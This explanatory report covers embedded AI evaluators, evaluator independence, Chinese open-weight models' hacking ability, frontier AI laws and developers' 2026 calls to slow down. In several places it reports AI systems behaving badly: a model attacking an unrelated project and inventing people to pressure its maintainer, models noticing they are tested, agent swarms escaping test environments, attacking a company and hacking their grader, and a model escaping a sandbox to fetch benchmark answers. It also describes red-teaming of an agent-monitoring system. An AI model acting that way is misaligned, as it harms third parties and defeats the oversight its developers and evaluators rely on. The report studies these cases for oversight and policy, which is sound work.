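An embedded evaluator has ongoing, employee-like access inside a developer. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluation in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, as the first step of a wider plan to slow AI development. He wanted evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished product.

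A good reason to have evaluators work on site alongside a developer's staff is that they might hear about incidents the developer has not yet made public. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known for months before telling the public that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki. An evaluator who tests finished models for ten days would never hear of such an incident.

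Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions of sensitive information in categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into each category.

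Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the developer or depend on it. METR fits this description fairly well. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also engaged, fits it less clearly. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture earns its money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it would lose more than an evaluation contract if it fell out with a leading supplier. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody has yet settled how to pay for independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report.

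Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisor, who works for a public authority that can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them, and they can't order it to change anything. But they have the advantage of being able to publish, while American bank examiners must generally keep their findings confidential.

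Even legal power may not be enough to get problems fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made sure the bank fixed them quickly enough. An evaluator without legal power has to rely on the company's fear of embarrassment or its desire to know about its problems.

Other developers have given outside evaluators more limited access. In October, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new ones, according to METR's *Updates*. Their access was deep, but brief and for a single purpose. METR's published work up to early November includes no continuing arrangement like Anthropic's at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or anywhere else. All the developers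 that signed the White House accord in September made a much looser promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Amodei would like legislation to require embedded evaluators everywhere. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as the third of five principles from Amodei's proposal.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR's most thorough study so far examined how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up in its own research at less than double, but a confidential version expressed less certainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

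METR then made its own estimate using Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. It compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. In the main analysis, they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

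After considering non-public evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier one.

This is close to the doubling that can trigger Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead. METR measured progress somewhat differently, so its figure can't show whether the company has reached that doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

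Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that he had reached many of the same conclusions himself, and admitted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check. Nobody has publicly linked any change in Anthropic's plans to the study.

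### What changed after evaluators spoke up

The largest change METR can claim came from its early work prototyping the idea that developers should strengthen their safeguards as tests show their models becoming more capable. It published the idea in September 2023, the month Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy. METR therefore deserves some of the credit for the policies that other companies then copied.

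METR's criticism of particular documents has had smaller effects. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. It had also neglected the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* agreed that the risk was very low but still called the evidence inadequate. By August, Anthropic's next report included an estimate of the speed-up. Anthropic may have added it because of METR's criticism or because the speed-up had become too large to leave out.

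The UK institute got a more alarming result in July, when it tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without cyber safeguards. The model attacked a real software project unrelated to the test and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that this did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

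In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". When the institute tested newer Claude models, they attacked less often, but their output also mentioned being tested more often, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The test itself was also hazardous, because an evaluator who removes a model's safeguards and connects it to the internet can cause the kind of accident the test is meant to prevent.

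On 1 December the institute published results for two of OpenAI's models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run that finished. The newer model's median cost was $168. The conditions favoured the models, since their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded in breaking into the network.

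OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and the institute said its result supported that rating. The result appeared about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale and did not change the company's judgement. Such confirmation is still useful, because a government deciding how quickly to repair its own software has more reason to act when the warning comes from an organisation with no product to sell.

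### Whether tests help developers build faster

Researchers can use a hard test to find out what their model can't yet do, which helps them improve it. The best-known dispute about this concerns FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. Existing models solved about 2% of them. In December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch revealed only after that announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and their solutions.

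OpenAI's contract had kept Epoch from disclosing this earlier. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known, and some said they weren't sure they would have contributed if they had. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted Epoch had made a mistake in not being more open. He said OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the material. When Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April, it scored about 10%. This result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, and OpenAI had probably given its own version more computing power.

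Epoch withheld the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI as a check. If a model scores much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the withheld ones, something is wrong. But 50 problems are too few to detect a modest advantage. A model with a true success rate of 25% would, by luck, score between about 13% and 37% on them 19 times out of 20.

FrontierMath probably sped OpenAI up a little, by giving it a good measure of progress in a field where it had few. OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write problems itself, so the acceleration is only the difference in time and quality between those problems and Epoch's. The damage to Epoch's independence was more serious, because OpenAI both owned the test and took it, and the people who helped build it had no chance to refuse.

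METR takes no money from AI companies, but its results can still help them. It is best known for measuring models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half the time. In 2025 METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months. When a nonprofit finds that a model can do longer tasks than any other, the result is good advertising for the developer and may lead investors or rival developers to spend more.

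Christiano defended this kind of work in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), when the team that became METR was still part of his organisation. He accepted that publishing what models can do might increase investment in them, but thought it reduced the risk anyway, because companies and governments respond better to a danger they understand, and because of the overhang argument he had made about RLHF. He also thought that agents built from language models were safer than the likely alternatives because they do much of their reasoning in words. His argument has become stronger in one way. In 2023 a developer could still learn from a test result that agents were worth building, but the leading developers now measure their own models on hundreds of benchmarks and learn little about capabilities from outsiders.

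The danger of creating a target may now be greater for safety tests. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, pointed out that if a company runs the same tests throughout training and keeps adjusting the model until it passes, any model it releases will pass. Passing is then weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a similar doubt about the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. An evaluator can reduce the problem by keeping some tests secret from the developer, but this works only as long as the developer doesn't run them itself.

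Embedded evaluators can also speed up development by leaking secrets. A rival might learn how to keep up with Anthropic from the evidence of how fast it is moving, and thieves who can't get into Anthropic may try its evaluators instead. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In March attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and in May they searched its systems for weaknesses and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

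### Whether access softens criticism

An evaluator has a reason to avoid offending a developer that can exclude it. METR has been unusually frank about this, writing that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit for this reason, and objected only to the redactions it thought most important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not fully defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, which someone choosing a developer to work for or invest in would want. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

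METR has come to depend more on developers as models have improved. In June, it gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and found that they were no longer hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do (METR 2026). For Mythos 5.1, it relied mostly on Anthropic's own benchmark scores and answers. An evaluator with harder tests of its own would need less from the company, but such tests take a lot of work to build. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford some of that work.

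METR's funding is mostly independent of the developers. It refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies. It has also received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn finances the fund and holds part of his fortune in Anthropic shares. There is no sign that this has influenced METR, and Tallinn has been more critical of Anthropic than METR has. But large donors who are interested in AI risk and have no connection to an AI company are hard to find.

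If evaluators do hold back, their reassuring findings lose more value than their warnings. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in ten is dangerous and that evaluators never raise a false alarm. If a strict evaluator flags 90% of the dangerous models, a model it doesn't flag has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If a gentler evaluator flags half of them, the chance is about 5%. A warning from either is equally convincing. On this reasoning, METR's statement that Anthropic may have crossed its warning threshold deserves more weight than METR's agreement that the risk was low.

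The same applies to endorsements, since a developer gains credibility by announcing that METR is working inside the company, before METR has found anything. METR has had to explain that it had not audited any company or provided meaningful oversight, because people assumed it would tell them if something were badly wrong. Embedded access makes that assumption more accurate, but six people can't watch everything at a company of Anthropic's size, and they can't publish what Anthropic classes as sensitive.

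Cotra argues that it is too early to speak of verifying or auditing safety, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies don't make standard claims about risk that an outsider could prove false. If the evidence stays private, the public has to rely on the judgement of a few experts, and other researchers can't improve the methods. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has said that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights.

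Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Until a government provides that support, Anthropic can end its own arrangement, and developers that never invited evaluators in can continue without them.

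## Developers that are behind, in China, or unwilling

Most evaluators concentrate on the leading developers. Outsiders who do this learn little about the companies that may reach the same capabilities a few months later, and they have less influence over what those companies do. These companies matter most for weakest-link risks, which depend on the least careful developer.

### Who signs

Public commitments cover more companies than testing agreements do, because signing one requires little of a company. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised safety frameworks and agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, according to the UK government. The government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists more companies added by February 2025.

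The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to makers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, and xAI, which signed only the safety chapter.

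On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories promise to disclose known risks, build ways to shut their models down, and support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

| Developer | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
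| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Yes | Safety chapter only | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | No |
| Zhipu | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba | No | No | No |

The Paris list was still changing after the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries and ten companies, and said others could still join. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the US and China had not signed, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it was too weak.

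One missing signature is weak evidence that a company is unwilling. Google did not sign in Paris, but it signed the EU code and lets the UK AI Security Institute study its models. SpaceXAI signed the EU code's chapter on catastrophic risks but not the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta is a clearer case of refusal. It declined to sign the EU code when its main American rivals signed (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. But Meta signed the White House accord in September 2026, so it is willing to make promises to some governments.

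Signing the Seoul commitments is also weak evidence that a developer is cautious. In June 2026, two years after Zhipu signed them, its GLM-5.2 was the open-weight model best at hacking. The commitments let each company decide what risk is acceptable, and Zhipu may have judged this one acceptable.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, also signed domestic safety commitments drawn up by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed industry body. They promised to set up safety teams and test their models for dangers. As with the Seoul commitments, nobody outside the companies enforces these promises.

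### How far behind the Chinese models are

On general tests, the best Chinese open-weight model trails the leaders by between three and ten months. Hacking is worth measuring separately because governments have tested it more than any other dangerous ability.

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches on the way to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The American models reached the last stage on about half the flaws,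 but Kimi K3 never reached it.

Kimi K3 did better in a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

One proposed explanation for the weak result is that Kimi K3 learned from a model with safeguards against hacking. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from Claude would have seen few examples of hacking. If so, a leading developer's safeguards can limit an imitator's model without the imitator's consent.

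Any such limit was gone by December 2026, when the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model matched Anthropic's best model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. No open-weight model had reached that level before. In July, the institute had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It thinks this gap has broadly held since.

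Even if developers that are behind stay equally far behind, the danger can grow because their models keep getting more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the institute's hacking tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Anthropic can monitor how customers use Mythos and block dangerous requests, but Moonshot can't do either once someone has downloaded Kimi's weights.

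### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot had tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous. During training, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot found two causes. The general training data included material about computer security, and the reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, included security exercises. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

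Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test gave each model the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. The uncut version succeeded on 90.5% of tasks and the released model on 81%. Kimi K3 had succeeded on 33.3%, and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash on 85.7%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

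The cut doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. An attacker could use DeepSeek's open-weight model instead, so the best freely available score on this test is 85.7% rather than 90.5%. That reduction is about half as large as the cut to Moonshot's own model, and the public would lose even that protection if another developer released a model as good as Moonshot's uncut version.

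Removing data may also work better against some parts of an attack than others. Moonshot's test measures how well a model writes exploits, while the institute's networks also require it to plan, explore and recover from mistakes over many steps. A model can learn those skills from ordinary programming data, which Moonshot kept. This may be why Kimi K3.1 Pro trails DeepSeek's model on Moonshot's test but set a record for open-weight models on the institute's networks.

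Still, removing data has an advantage over training a model to refuse. Anyone with the weights can easily undo refusals, but restoring missing knowledge requires finding suitable data and training the model on it. Few developers of any kind have published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the removed data.

### Whether outsiders influenced the choice

Moonshot said that it did not want open weights to extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as people checking old software that rarely gets a security review, and that capabilities should spread gradually.

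There is no public evidence that an evaluator, funder or adviser persuaded Moonshot to do this, but the company was under a lot of outside pressure. The British and American institutes published their results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights. That month the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. In August, Kimi K3 drew more criticism when it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A company in that position has reasons to look responsible, and Moonshot's managers knew that foreign governments would test the next model for hacking.

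Moonshot may also have borrowed an idea from OpenAI, which in August 2025 justified releasing an open-weight model partly by showing that it added little to the dangerous abilities of models people could already download. Moonshot's principle is similar but looser, because Moonshot compares its model with closed models, which have safeguards that a downloaded model lacks.

Moonshot's engineers might have decided on the cut themselves, or Chinese officials might have asked for it. If outsiders did play a part, the most likely influence was public testing, which didn't require an invitation from Moonshot and gave it no chips, money or endorsement. The testing also gave Moonshot little help in building a model that was better at hacking, because the institutes reported scores and stages of attack, not working exploits.

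### Expert dialogues and the incident hotline

Chinese and Western scientists have been discussing AI safety with each other for longer than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, bring together researchers from both sides, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Such meetings give each side a better idea of what the other believes, but nobody has publicly traced a Chinese company's decision to one of them.

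The governments went further during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, agreeing to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), so the name doesn't limit the talks to AI far beyond human ability. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that, before the summit, officials had discussed early warnings of possible threats.

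A hotline between the US and Chinese governments might help if, for example, an AI agent from a Chinese company broke out of a test and attacked an American hospital. The US government might mistake this for a deliberate attack by China and retaliate. A quick message explaining the accident and how to recognise and block the agent could prevent retaliation and limit the damage, without either government having to reveal how the model works.

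The agreement leaves much of this undecided. Bessent said in November that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. A channel that officials use for minor incidents is more likely to work in a serious one.

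The hotline connects governments, so Moonshot would have to tell Beijing about an incident before Beijing could tell Washington. A company that expects punishment for an accident may not report it. The hotline therefore depends on domestic reporting rules that companies will follow.

### For and against helping followers

Few outsiders work with followers, so a modest effort might achieve a lot. Many safety methods that Anthropic or OpenAI already uses would be new to a smaller developer. A follower with a small safety team may also welcome free advice more than a leader would. Trager and colleagues' model also favours offering small improvements to careless developers.

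An outsider can mainly gain time for defenders. Suppose a leading developer's model reaches some level of hacking ability in June, and the best open-weight model reaches it in October. Defenders have four months to repair their software before everyone has the same tool. If open-weight developers adopt a filtering method that sets their models back a month in hacking, defenders have until November. But every open-weight developer near the frontier has to adopt the method, or attackers will use a model from one that didn't. If the outsider's help also speeds these developers up by a month, defenders again have only until October.

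The speed-up could also do harm by leading the top companies to take more risk. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes more risk when the runner-up gets closer. Real leaders watch Chinese developers and might react the same way to even a small gain. Risk compensation could also cancel some of the safety benefit.

The national security objections are harder to quantify. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot copied an American model and had access to chips that the US doesn't allow China to buy. An American who advises such a company could break export rules, or help improve a model that China's armed forces later use. Even advice on safeguards can help with copying, since someone who knows exactly how Anthropic's filters work may be better able to get around them. Publishing a method openly avoids some of these problems, because US export rules generally exempt published research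 and a foreign company can use the method without working with anyone. But open publication offers no chance to persuade a reluctant company, or to check that it uses the method properly.

What the outsider shares matters more than who receives it.

| Kind of help | What a follower can do with it | Capability it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Look for the same fault in its own models | Very little, if they omit working attack code |
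| Ways to filter dangerous data | Remove material before training | Usually less than none, since the model loses skills |
| Test designs and scoring rules | Measure dangers in a way others can compare | Little |
| The test tasks themselves | Run the same test, or train on it | Some, and a lot for hacking |
| Training that makes models follow instructions | Make models more obedient and useful | A lot |
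| Chips, money or engineers | Train larger models | Most of all |

Sharing test tasks requires the most care. Moonshot found that security exercises in its reinforcement learning made the model better at hacking, so a developer that receives a large set of realistic hacking tests could use them for training. An evaluator can instead describe how the test works, run it privately and report the score. The Paris Call's planned public repository of test results and testing tools would help developers that are behind, but it would have to exclude the most dangerous tasks.

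### Choosing developers by law

A legislature can also decide which developers to cover by writing a threshold into law. A company above the threshold has to comply even if it is unwilling to engage, and the law gives it no money, talent or endorsement in return. The usual thresholds are revenue and the number of calculations used in training.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
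| EU AI Act, rules for the most advanced models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by presumption | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | In force since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers; the larger companies must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
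| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Register, publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Fines under the New York law reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is small for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the law relies partly on embarrassing violators. Illinois is the first state to require annual audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unlike METR's work at Anthropic, these audits will not require the developer's consent.

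Meta's refusal to sign the EU code shows that a developer's goodwill matters much less once there is a law. Companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). Meta therefore gave up a simpler way to prove compliance and the lighter scrutiny that signatories could expect, but it still has the same duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, examine a model and recall it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

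Numerical thresholds can miss dangerous companies. As a rough rule, training takes six operations for each parameter the model uses, for each word fragment it reads. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and reads 40 trillion fragments needs

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is more than twice the EU's threshold, but less than a quarter of California's. Distilling a stronger model saves operations, so companies that follow by copying are the most likely to stay below the thresholds. A revenue threshold can also miss companies that give their models away, since they may earn little from them. Legislators chose these limits partly to spare small companies the paperwork, and lower limits would cover many companies that pose no serious danger.

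The American laws are also hard to enforce against Chinese developers. California's attorney general can sue a company in Beijing that publishes its weights, but would struggle to collect a fine from one with no office or assets in the state. China's government has far more power over them. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering many chatbots to the Chinese public, though the assessment is largely about political content. The government could add a test of whether models can help with hacking or biological weapons to that process, without relying on developers to volunteer.

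## The call by developers' leaders to slow down in 2026

Within nine hours on one Saturday in September 2026, leaders of the top American developers (the heads of Anthropic, SpaceXAI and OpenAI and the chairman of Google DeepMind) all said that AI development should go more slowly. People worried about AI had wanted this for years, but in 2023 none of the AI companies Tallinn had funded signed the letter asking for a six-month pause. If money, board seats, jobs and tests can influence a developer's leaders, the effect should be visible in these statements.

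### The July statement and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI research might soon be automated, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. The published list has 1,171 names, but other counts differ, presumably because people kept signing.

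The request was modest, since the signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed it, so it wasn't simply a message from staff to management.

That month, OpenAI had to deal with a swarm of its own agents that had broken out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face without human direction (Fortune, 2026). According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The agents kept to one boundary by not trying to deceive people into giving them access, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that they clearly failed to keep to others.

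OpenAI slowed some of its work weeks before its leaders called for a general slowdown. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran code during training, and it later restored a more restricted version. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. On 7 August it found early evidence that one of these models, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach OpenAI's "Critical" rating. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. But it started training a significantly more powerful model ten days later, and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

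In his essay of 6 September, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep growing at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Two days later Jacob Coxon announced their resignation from Anthropic.

### Amodei's essay and the endorsements

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he said two things had convinced him that companies must slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had shown how badly a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

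Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023. Nobody had a good idea of how to use the extra time, because models were then too weak to deceive people or act on their own. He compared studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Current models show many of the faults that researchers need to understand, so he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

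Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators. Amodei also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and he wanted democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He warned that some agreements between companies would need government support for legal reasons. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

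According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct, though the details needed work.

The leaders gave up very little by agreeing. Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and founded xAI the same year. Hassabis had stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive a month earlier, so he no longer ran the company day to day. Altman gave up more, because he also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 so that it could concentrate on safety work. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators. By early November, however, METR had announced no continuing arrangement there. Huamani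 also reported that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

Seventeen days after the essay, all four companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation, but it left out speed, the main subject of his essay.

The leaders made their detailed proposals in November. On the 22nd, Pachocki suggested a way to measure how far models had advanced. On the 30th, Amodei published a second essay with five principles for legislation, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents such limits as a way to keep humans in control while still building smarter AI.

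### Waiting periods

Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Developers have used AI for years to write code that filters training data, which worries almost nobody. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor through a process no human understands. To keep developers from reaching that point, he proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the period. The wait would give evaluators and safety staff time to study the model before it influences the next one.

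An invented example shows how much time this adds. Suppose the next model requires six months of research at the present pace, and a newly finished model would double that pace. Without a waiting period, the research takes three months. With a wait of two and a half months, the developer first does two and a half months' work at the old pace, then finishes the other three and a half months' work in 1.75 months. The total is 4.25 months, so the rule has added 1.25. More generally, if the wait is d and the new model multiplies the pace by k,

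delay = d × (1 − 1/k),

as long as the wait ends before the research does. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the same wait would add 2.25 months. The rule therefore slows developers most when AI speeds up research most, and the delays add up over successive models.

A developer could weaken the rule by releasing many small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable. Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, so a regulator would have to measure the total improvement over some period. Someone would also have to check which models the researchers were using. An embedded evaluator with access to internal records could do that, but an outsider who tests finished models could not.

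### Caps on computing power for research

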